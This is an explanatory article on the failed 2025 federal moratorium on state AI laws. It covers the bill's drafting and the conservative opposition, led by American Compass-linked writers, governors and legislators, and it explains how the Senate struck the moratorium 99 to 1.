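# American Compass and the conservative opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

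## What the moratorium would have done to state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. Democrats opposed this moratorium, and so did a good part of the American right. The opponents on the right were Republican governors and state legislators, American Compass (the think tank Oren Cass founded), and other populist conservatives, who distrust large companies and accept government action on behalf of workers and families. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

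Supporters wanted to prevent what they called a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws, all of which a company operating nationwide must obey. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, also presented it as a way to stay ahead of China in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*.

### Why a rule about state law needed federal money

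The moratorium would have temporarily preempted state AI laws. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, with or without federal rules to replace it, and the moratorium included no replacement rules. State AI statutes would have stayed on the books, and legislatures could have passed new ones, but no state or local government could have enforced them until the moratorium expired. The Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025), a critical analysis, counted more than 149 existing laws at risk in over 40 states.

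Congress had blocked state rules without replacing them before, but more narrowly. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and reduced federal regulation of them. The act did not affect state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning or pilots' licenses. An aviation equivalent of the moratorium would have covered any state law regulating airplanes.

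Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits the bill to provisions that concern federal spending and revenue. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, judges whether a provision complies, and keeping one that doesn't takes 60 votes.

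The Byrd rule excludes provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental", and a bare ban on enforcing state laws neither spends money nor raises it. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025), written for the free-market R Street Institute, gives one defense, that a uniform national market would help the economy grow and so bring in more tax. Almost any economic policy could pass on that reasoning. The safer route was to make the ban a condition of a grant, so that Washington offers a state money and the state promises in return not to enforce its AI laws. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025) explains that the ban then had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending.

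### The House text

The ban in the House version, by contrast, applied regardless of funding. The House passed that version on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to put commercial AI into federal computer systems, and subsection (c) barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" (Congressional Record, 2025).

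The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation meant to influence or replace a human decision. An ordinary credit score probably fits that definition. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned in May 2025 that the ban would reach the permitting and construction of data centers. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* repeated the point in 2026, citing the word "hardware". Applying that word to a building is something of a stretch, though it is more plausible for the machines inside.

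The exceptions took up more room than the ban:

- A state could enforce a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to help AI spread, for instance by easing permits.
- It could enforce a law that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes or fees), unless the requirement came from federal law or from a "generally applicable law" that treated AI like other systems doing a comparable job.
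- Fees and bonds had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.
- Any provision stayed enforceable to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added this one late, IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported, partly to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

The text joins the first three conditions with "and", so a strict reading could have required a law to meet all three. Hardly any consumer protection law would have done so, since hardly any exists to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer treat the three as alternatives, which is probably what the drafters meant, but a company fighting a state law could have argued for the strict reading.

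Most of the argument was about the second exception, for generally applicable laws, which cover AI without singling it out, as a law against fraud does. Frazier and Thierer expected California's general privacy statute to survive, while a new rule that only companies using AI must assess their effects on privacy could have been blocked. They advised states to write neutral laws. Instead of banning AI-driven discrimination in lending, for example, a state might strengthen its discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That advice might well have failed, because automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium protected from state regulation. To be safe, the state would have had to write a rule that also covered lending decisions made without automation.

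It is harder to say whether Tennessee could still have enforced its ELVIS Act under the House text. The state passed the act in 2024 to protect musicians from unauthorized commercial use of their voices. The act's neutral wording favored Tennessee, since it forbids reproducing an artist's voice by any technological means. But Tennessee passed it because AI had made such imitation much better, and the companies it constrains are mostly AI companies. The moratorium would not have affected any part of the act that carried a criminal penalty, but its effect on the civil provisions was uncertain. LawAI found no court decisions that did much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI, and expected different courts to reach different answers.

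### The Senate text and the broadband money

On June 5 Cruz, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, replaced the House provision with one attached to BEAD, the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. According to Lawfare, a formula sets each state's share of the program's $42.45 billion, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, must approve the state's plan for spending it. Cruz's text added $500 million, which states could also use for AI infrastructure, and made compliance with the moratorium a condition.

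The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text of the first Senate draft. Subsection (q) repeated the ten-year ban. Subsection (p) barred NTIA, from enactment onward, from committing BEAD money to a state "not in compliance with subsection (q)". An addition to subsection (g) let the agency "deobligate", or take back, grant money from a state that broke the ban. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, points out that subsection (q) did not mention accepting money, so the ban would have bound every state, including those that refused the grant. Cruz's later revisions tied the ban more closely to the funding.

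The Senate text also changed the exceptions. It exempted requirements that came from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", without also requiring them to treat comparable systems alike. But it dropped the exception for criminal penalties. Alvarez gives the example of a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The statute would have remained enforceable under the House text but might not have under the Senate text.

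Everyone agreed that the condition applied to the new $500 million, but they disagreed about the original $42.45 billion. Cruz's side argued that subsection (p) covered only money that NTIA committed after enactment, and that NTIA had already committed all of the original money to the states, so a state that disliked the condition could decline the new funds. Tech Policy Press published the reply that drafters who wanted to cover only the new funds could have named them.

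Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that NTIA could withdraw the old grants and attach the new conditions when it paid them out again. The new money came to 1.2 percent of the program. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, agreed in substance. The clause on taking money back covered all "grant funds", with no limit by date or source, so a state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the ban, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband grant. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if NTIA withdrew its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have had to accept the moratorium to get the money back.

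By the end of June, Cruz's office and Cantwell disagreed mainly about whether states could refuse the extra BEAD money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Cruz's office held that states could lose existing BEAD money only if they took the extra funds. It thus conceded that participating states would put existing money at risk, on average about $85 for each new dollar. Cantwell thought that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until it took the new money, which Cruz's office denied. Lutnick did not describe the scheme as optional. In a post that the Center for American Progress quoted, he wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI".

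The parliamentarian found on June 21 that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, CFO Dive reported. On June 25 Cruz published a revision that called the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause", and according to the Center for American Progress, she advised him that it might break the rules and needed rewriting. By June 27, according to the Brennan Center, she had ruled that the provision could pass by simple majority only if it affected just the new $500 million, and she cleared it the same day. Yet Arnold and Bullock found that the clause on taking back all "grant funds" was still in the text on June 30. The parliamentarian's ruling determined what the Senate could pass with 51 votes, but it would not have bound a court or a Commerce Secretary interpreting the statute later.

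The Senate text made Tennessee's ELVIS Act slightly easier to defend but much riskier to enforce. The wording on general laws was looser, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* said participating states would keep "tech-neutral laws", including those on intellectual property. But worry about AI had still prompted the act, the text no longer protected criminal penalties, and Tennessee could now lose its broadband grant if it wrongly judged the act exempt. Bullock and Arnold concluded that private companies, as well as the Commerce Department, could probably enforce the ban, since courts had allowed such suits under similar language in the airline act. An AI company could have raised the moratorium as a defense against a claim from the state, or gone to federal court before the state acted.

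### The Blackburn–Cruz version

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected to the moratorium partly because of the ELVIS Act. On June 29 and 30 she and Cruz announced a compromise. It shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and listed kinds of law that would count as generally applicable, including laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice). Blackburn told Axios (2025) that the change would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

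Under a new test in the same sentence of the bill, a law on the list would have been exempt from the moratorium only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems in pursuing its wider purpose. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought this probably undid the exemption Blackburn had negotiated. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their output, so its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies and can fairly be called disproportionate. They did not think the test applied only to the last item on the list, the common law, because a comma separates the test from the whole list and because a body of law as general as the common law is unlikely to burden AI in particular. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, independently reached the same view of the ELVIS Act, observing that many laws against harms from AI must burden AI disproportionately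 to work at all.

Supporters disagreed. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argues that the new list only confirms existing exemptions, and that the more likely abuse is states disguising AI regulation as general law. But it does not explain what the burden test was for if not to limit the list. Tennessee's best argument would have been that Congress had named rights of publicity, and a court might hesitate to read the test so strictly that naming them had no effect. That argument is respectable, but the state would have had to win it in litigation.

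The burden test also affected laws well beyond Tennessee's. The previous Senate draft had exempted any generally applicable law. The compromise required such laws to pass the burden test too, and Arnold and Bullock expected some laws on facial recognition and data protection to lose their exemption as a result. The compromise may therefore have protected fewer state laws, although it was meant to protect more. Blackburn soon abandoned it, and Axios (2025) reported that by July 1 she supported removing the moratorium altogether.

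## American Compass's case against the moratorium, and the replies

Blackburn wanted the moratorium to exempt particular laws. Other conservatives thought Congress should not free the AI industry from state law under any wording. Their reasons came from an older dispute on the American right about how far to trust markets. American Compass has been near the center of that dispute since Oren Cass founded it in 2020.

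### American Compass and its doubts about AI

Cass was policy director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. He now opposes what he calls "market fundamentalism" and wants tariffs, higher taxes on the rich and a conservative labor movement. Free-market Republicans have objected to these positions. According to The Hill's *This small but influential think tank is charting a controversial course*, Americans for Tax Reform had interns hand out leaflets comparing Cass to Senator Elizabeth Warren, and the president of the Club for Growth said Republican policy circles would never accept American Compass as legitimate.

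American Compass had only about ten staff and a budget of just over $2 million in June 2025, but Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke at its anniversary gala on June 3. Two days later, Cruz published his Senate version of the moratorium. Vance disagreed with the think tank about preemption. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that he argued Washington had to override the states to keep "progressive" ones from controlling AI's future.

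Neither Cass nor American Compass appears to have published a position on the moratorium between May and July 2025. American Compass's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a dinner that May on whether AI was a friend or foe of the American worker, and a summit on online age verification, but it does not mention the moratorium. The fullest argument from anyone at the think tank comes from Brad Littlejohn, its director of programs and education. He held that post by September 2025, according to his biography in WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*, but it is unclear whether he had joined before the Senate vote. He has thanked American Compass for supporting his work on AI, but he made the arguments in his own name.

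Cass himself doubted that AI deserved so much attention. In American Compass' *Is It Interesting to Say That AI Isn't That Interesting?*, written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, he described himself as "deeply underwhelmed". He granted that AI could transform industries and give criminals and enemies new powers. But he classed it as a general purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose best uses people discover slowly and whose full effects take decades. On that view, AI continues the growth of the last two centuries. In another American Compass column, prompted by an AI-written tariff plan someone had emailed him, he argued that people who expect machines to replace human judgment tend to misunderstand what judgment is. He wrote both columns before much of the recent progress in AI, so they are a poor guide to what the technology can do now.

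Abigail Ball, who took over as executive director when Cass became chief economist, publicly disagreed with his column in a reply titled "Here's Why Oren Is Wrong About AI". The American Compass Podcast episode *What the AI Debate Gets Wrong with Colin Kahl* recommends both pieces. Ball has also written about how workers and policymakers should respond as AI moves into white-collar jobs.

This disagreement probably matters less for the moratorium than one might expect. Supporters' case depended on AI being exceptional, because they were asking Congress to suspend powers that states use over most other products. If AI is more like electricity, it is hard to see why states should have to leave it alone for a decade, and if it is already reaching office work, a decade is a long time for states to wait before regulating it.

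### Blocking state rules without writing federal ones

Littlejohn's first complaint was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, which he wrote after the moratorium's defeat, he recalls supporters promising "one national standard" when Congress had no proposal for one. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation had raised the same objection in Fox News in June 2025.

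Supporters replied that Congress needed time. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than a thousand AI bills in state and local legislatures in less than six months, and argued that a pause would let Congress write a unified framework before the rules multiplied. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, agreed. He had signed the first broad state law on AI, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes him hoping that a pause of several years would lead to "a true 50-state solution". His support is some evidence for the pause because he had seen firsthand how hard it was to make such a law workable.

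But nothing in the bill obliged Congress to use the time. Companies often ask Congress for a federal law because state laws are giving them trouble, and the moratorium would have removed most of that trouble. A pause of a year or two, with federal legislation already drafted, would have been much easier to defend. The five years in the Blackburn–Cruz version still seem too long for this purpose.

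Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom AEI credits with proposing the moratorium in 2024, put more weight on federal legislation after the moratorium was defeated. In September 2025, he told a House subcommittee that Congress had to act promptly on a national policy framework for AI (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). Littlejohn was also asking Congress to write a framework by then, though the two would want very different things in it.

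The history of preemption also supports Littlejohn on this point. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has typically replaced them with a substantive federal rule. Under the Supreme Court decisions that Carnegie cites, the Constitution does not allow Congress to forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The best-known of these decisions is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting.

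Supporters could have cited the Airline Deregulation Act in reply. The Court explained in *Murphy* that the act was valid because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state controls, and a lawyer for the AI industry could have said the same of the moratorium. That argument might have persuaded a court, but the comparison is weaker as a guide to policy. Congress freed airlines from economic regulation after a federal agency had controlled their fares and routes for forty years, so it had a good idea of what it was giving up, whereas it had no comparable experience of regulating AI.

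### Markets, families and the technology companies

Littlejohn wants government to redirect AI development, not stop it. He compares markets to rivers, which follow the path of least resistance and can wash away whole communities if nobody intervenes. His model for technology policy is the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that builds levees and dams. The Corps cannot stop a river, but it can close off some channels and let the water cut another path to the sea. He argues that government should likewise close off the uses of AI that make easy money by exploiting people, and that companies will then put their effort into better ones.

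*Beyond Safetyism*, published in American Affairs in August 2025, describes in more detail how AI companies would try to make money. For about 25 years, the large technology companies have earned their money mostly by holding people's attention. AI companies have data centers to pay for and investors to repay, so the essay predicts that they will do the same, with chatbots that flatter users and pose as friends. It proposes that companies verify users' ages and require a parent's consent before a child can use generative AI. The age check would apply to a math program with a tutor that chats, but not to one that only adapts its exercises to the student.

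The essay calls the proposal modest, partly because the companies already claim to have such limits. OpenAI said on its help page that ChatGPT was not for children under 13 and that older teenagers needed a parent's permission. Yet signing up took about twenty seconds, with no check of the user's age or request for a parent's permission. A state law forcing companies to enforce their own limits would have singled out AI, so the moratorium would probably have blocked it, at least before the Blackburn–Cruz version added children's online safety to the exceptions. Tutor (2025) argued mainly, in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, that the moratorium would paralyze child-protection laws, an area in which states had led the country.

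Supporters could point out that the moratorium left many laws in force. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, stressed that existing tort law would survive, so a family could still sue a company whose chatbot had harmed a child. This is true, and it matters because the threat of damages can change how a company designs a product. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, while an age-check requirement is meant to keep the child away from the product. Courts had also barely begun to decide who is responsible when a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves.

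Thierer raises a more fundamental objection in written testimony for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He asks whether AI will be "born free" or born in a "regulatory cage", and he credits American success in technology to the first approach. Regulators would have to know in advance which channels to close, and they could easily close a useful one. Littlejohn's comparison does not address this problem, because engineers can survey the valley before they build, but nobody knows in advance what AI will be good for. Littlejohn's argument is most convincing for harms that people can already see, which may be why the American Affairs essay starts with children and leaves unemployment and rogue superintelligence for later.

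The comparison is also awkward because the Army Corps of Engineers is a federal agency. Rivers cross state lines, and a levee in one state can push the flood into the next. Taken literally, the comparison supports national regulation of AI more than it supports fifty state regimes. Littlejohn could fairly answer that Washington was telling states to stop enforcing their own protections without offering federal ones in their place.

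Many conservatives also thought the industry had done nothing to earn the moratorium. The American Spectator's *The Big Beautiful Bill’s Moratorium on AI Regulation Is Dangerous* found it remarkable that lawmakers would trust technology companies so soon after what it called their abuses over COVID, elections and social media. Littlejohn similarly argued that Silicon Valley's old motto, "move fast and break things", describes what has happened to families and workers.

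Richards replied that differing state laws hurt small businesses most. A company like Google can afford lawyers in fifty states and a startup can't, so heavy regulation may protect the very companies that populists dislike. This is a serious objection to badly written state laws, but a weak defense of the moratorium, which would have given Google the same relief as a startup. Congress could have limited the pause to small firms, and states can exempt small firms from their own laws.

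### The patchwork and the California problem

Littlejohn also appeals to federalism and to subsidiarity, the principle that the most local body able to handle a matter should handle it. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, made the more familiar version of this argument, telling The Washington Stand that states serve as "50 laboratories of democracy". That argument has some practical force for AI because nobody yet knows which rules work. Carnegie likewise advises policymakers to try different approaches before settling on the rules and who should make them.

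Thierer denies that AI is a local matter and speaks of "interstate algorithmic commerce". A company trains one model and sells it throughout the country, so one state's rule about the model can change the product in the other 49. AEI cites privacy law as a warning. Since California passed its privacy act in 2018, the number of state privacy laws has grown to 19, each with its own requirements. The Committee for Justice argues that those who invoke states' rights misread the Constitution, which it says calls for an integrated national market.

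The number of bills is weak evidence for the patchwork argument, since most bills never become law. Laws can also differ without conflicting. A Tennessee law on imitating singers' voices and a Colorado law on hiring software both add to a company's legal costs, but the company can obey both. Where states set different standards for the same thing, a company can usually meet the strictest one everywhere.

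That answer leads to what is probably the best argument for the moratorium. If every company meets the strictest state's standard, that state sets the rules for the rest. Thierer calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels Effect", in which companies apply European rules worldwide because a separate product for Europe would cost too much. California has a huge market and is home to many of the leading AI companies. Conservatives in Texas could end up living under AI rules written by California legislators they cannot vote out, which is hard to reconcile with federalism.

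The courts offer only limited protection against this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from farms in other states.

Conservative opponents of the moratorium shared some of its supporters' worry about other states' laws. *Beyond Safetyism* attacks Colorado's law as an attempt to write progressive ideas of fairness into software. That law requires companies to assess the effects of AI they use in important decisions such as hiring. Conservatives who opposed the moratorium therefore had to accept some laws they disliked in Colorado and California to keep the ones they liked in Tennessee, Utah and Texas.

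How good that bargain was depends on the kind of law. A state's rules on how a company builds and tests a model affect people in other states, because the company can't easily train a separate model for each state. A state's rules on how people use AI mostly affect only that state. Colorado, for example, can regulate how its employers use hiring software without changing how employers in Texas hire. The California argument is strong against rules on building and testing models but weak against rules on use, and the moratorium would have blocked both.

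The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as an example of narrow preemption paired with federal protections. The act sets national emission standards for new cars and bars most states from setting their own, since building a different engine for each state would be impractical. (California may apply for permission to set stricter standards, and other states may then copy them.) States remain free to regulate how people use cars already on the road. The federal override was justified because differing state laws applied to the design of a product with a national market, and because Congress was ready with a standard of its own. AI models are arguably that kind of product, but in 2025 Congress did not have a standard ready for them.

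Some people outside the Republican Party also wanted a narrower pause. Fung (2025), in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, written for the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, hoped the idea would survive even though the institute thought the budget bill fiscally irresponsible. A moratorium confined to rules on building models would have addressed the Sacramento Effect and left most child-safety and consumer laws alone. But it would have left the models without binding rules until Congress acted, and Littlejohn's first complaint would still have applied in full. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, agreed that the patchwork was a problem but opposed the moratorium, partly because it would have ended state experiments that might lead to better policy. That judgment seems about right for the bill as the House passed it.

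### Competition with China

For many supporters, China mattered more than any of this. When the Senate removed the moratorium, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation called the vote a major setback. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), he argued that China was pursuing a coordinated national strategy while conflicting state laws held American companies back. If AI determines which country is richer and better armed, even a small delay could be very harmful, and a few bad chatbots might seem tolerable by comparison.

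*Beyond Safetyism* replies that the United States was desperate to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in the nuclear arms race, but still tested its bombs over uninhabited Pacific atolls and did not let every well-funded entrepreneur open a weapons laboratory. But Bikini was uninhabited only because the government had moved its people off before testing there, and the government also exploded about a hundred bombs above ground in Nevada, with fallout that reached towns in Utah. The point about entrepreneurs is stronger, because Washington treated the arms race as a reason for tight public control, while the moratorium's supporters treated the AI race as a reason for less.

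The essay also argues that the AI race with China is not mainly about chatbots. It says the "vast majority" of Chinese AI research is in robotics and industry, which is surely an exaggeration, given how many good language models Chinese companies produce. But keeping American fourteen-year-olds away from AI companions would do little to slow work on robots, drugs or weapons. The China argument is strongest against state rules that would delay the training or release of the most advanced models, and few of the laws at risk in 2025 did that. Castro's own description of China also suggests that the United States should have a national strategy, which the moratorium did not contain.

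On his podcast, Cass and Colin Kahl, a defense official under President Biden, discussed whether "winning" the technology race with China is a sensible goal. But Cass has not dismissed the competition. He testified at a House hearing on the AI arms race in January 2026, according to American Compass. The think tank has also worked on strengthening American export controls on advanced AI chips, which would slow China by denying it hardware. A supporter of the moratorium could also want those controls, but they weaken the claim that Congress had to choose between overriding the states and losing to China.

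## How conservative opponents helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate

Opponents needed a simple majority of senators to vote for an amendment removing the moratorium from the budget bill. The Democratic caucus had 47 votes, so four Republicans would be enough, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article from the last days of June. For most of that month, few people expected a vote. Many insiders, including Vance and Senator John Cornyn of Texas, thought the parliamentarian would strike the provision under the Byrd rule. She cleared it on June 21, which left opponents about ten days to find four Republicans.

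### The moratorium's supporters

Cruz started with the support of House and Senate leadership and the White House, according to AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, promoted the moratorium in public. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

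An anonymous lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that the idea came less from the larger companies than from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that asked for it openly. The lobbyist said the larger companies also wanted it but feared looking greedy. An anonymous opponent may not be a reliable source, but the account fits Meta's behavior. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has given tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements for the moratorium. The industry was not unanimous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times.

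Vance shared the supporters' worry about California but was less committed to the moratorium than they were. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast on June 7, he said he also wanted to protect country artists in Nashville from AI companies, and that he could "kind of go both ways" (transcript in Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025)). The vice president breaks ties in the Senate, so his ambivalence was useful to the opponents.

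### Governors, attorneys general and state legislators

State attorneys general were the first to act against the moratorium. They enforce most consumer protection law, and it would have directly limited their ability to do so. In mid-May, before the House had voted, 40 of them asked Congress to drop the moratorium. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* lists Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia among them.

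In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter opposing the moratorium. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, was one of the letter's two lead authors. The legislators objected that the moratorium would block laws they had already passed, on matters such as consumer transparency and protections for artists, and keep them from responding to new problems. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google for five years, called the moratorium's ten-year term "a lifetime in technology" in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

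State legislators could embarrass their U.S. senators at home by opposing the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz and Cornyn asking them to remove the provision. Texas had just passed a child-protection law that involved AI, and its legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years. "My first reaction was: wait a minute," she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

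The governors probably had the most influence of the three groups. On June 27 Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been press secretary in Trump's first term, led 17 Republican governors in a letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The signers included the governors of Thune's and Johnson's home states, South Dakota and Louisiana, and Bill Lee of Tennessee, Blackburn's home state. The governors complained that Congress was burying the provision in a large bill without a public debate, but they praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. A Republican senator could therefore agree with them without seeming to oppose the president.

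The governors also had broadband grants to protect. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. The condition was meant to restrain California and New York, but it would have affected poor, rural, mostly Republican states most, and these had less AI regulation to begin with. Montana's governor, Greg Gianforte, was another of the signers.

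### Republicans in Congress, Bannon and Davis

Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky wrote to Thune in late June asking him to remove the moratorium. A fourth Republican, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, also opposed it. Their reasons differed. Hawley, a long-standing critic of the technology companies, objected to giving them special treatment. Johnson objected on federalism grounds and went further than most, because he did not want Congress to set a federal standard at that point either. "Let the states experiment," he said (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had expressed concerns without committing themselves.

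Any change the Senate made would send the bill back to the House, which had passed it by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for it in May and then said she had not known it contained the moratorium. Her claim was believable, since Brett Guthrie, whose committee wrote the provision, admitted that House leaders "didn't socialize" it among Republicans, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*. Greene called the moratorium a "poison pill" and said she would vote against the bill if it came back with the provision. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, had also asked in writing for the moratorium's removal.

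How much Greene's threat mattered is debatable. Jason Van Beek, a former Thune aide who was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Obsolete that a lone holdout would face "unbelievable pressure" from Trump and party leaders. In June, nobody knew what the final count would be. The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, so Greene could not have stopped it alone, but she would have needed only one more Republican to switch with her.

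On *War Room*, the show hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Mike Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis, who runs a conservative legal group called the Article III Project, was mainly concerned about censorship. Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop online platforms from silencing conservatives, and he expected companies to ignore those laws under the moratorium (Axios, 2025). His fear was reasonable because the House text defined an automated decision system in terms that could cover the software that ranks and removes posts.

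Davis told AP that he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Davis is the only source for this, and Cruz later said that Trump had liked the compromise with Blackburn. But after the Senate passed the bill without the moratorium, the White House said that Trump fully supported the result.

### Conservative analysts and the Signal group

Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank, gave Republicans specific reasons to worry about the moratorium. At least 12 states had passed laws requiring age checks or a parent's consent before children could use social media, and courts might well have treated a recommendation feed as an automated decision system. Cochrane was open to some preemption. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (Cochrane 2025), he suggested that Congress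 consider narrow limits on laws like California's and Colorado's.

Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life, wrote in Compact that the institute's poll found 55 percent of voters opposed the moratorium and 18 percent supported it. Among people aged 18 to 34, opponents outnumbered supporters by seven to one. Few voters can have known much about the provision, so the results must have depended heavily on how the pollsters described it. Even so, the moratorium's opponents could show nervous Republicans the institute's finding that Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points.

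Littlejohn, who took part, recalls that a good share of the people working on conservative AI policy, then a very small field, joined a group on the messaging app Signal to fight the moratorium. He credits the group with a "non-trivial role" in the moratorium's defeat. He was announcing the organization that later grew out of the group, so he had a reason to stress its importance, and he neither names the members nor describes what they did. He also puts the vote at 2:30 a.m., at least an hour and a half too early. Still, the claim is modest enough to be plausible. The last two days of the fight were mostly about a new clause, and a couple of dozen analysts could quickly tell Senate staff what it would do, even though they were too few to flood an office with calls.

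American Compass itself seems to have stayed out of the campaign against the moratorium. It signed neither of the large child-safety letters sent to congressional leaders on June 27 and June 30, although the Institute for Family Studies signed both. AP's account of the conservative campaign mentions Heritage but not American Compass, and no evidence has emerged that American Compass lobbied senators on the provision. Its known cause in that bill was taxes, and the president of the Club for Growth told The Hill that Cass had failed to get a higher top rate. Littlejohn's part in the Signal group is the clearest connection between the think tank and the moratorium's defeat, but he may not yet have worked there.

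### Democrats and child-safety groups

Democrats supplied most of the votes the opponents were counting on, and Cantwell had been preparing for weeks to add Republican ones. On June 18 she held an online discussion with Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, according to a chronology in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn therefore already had a Democratic partner when she needed one twelve days later.

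Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media and Encode organized the largest letters. Bereaved parents wrote separately, including Megan Garcia of Florida, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Garcia wrote that the moratorium would give companies a license to market dangerous products. She was much harder for a senator to dismiss than a trade association or a union.

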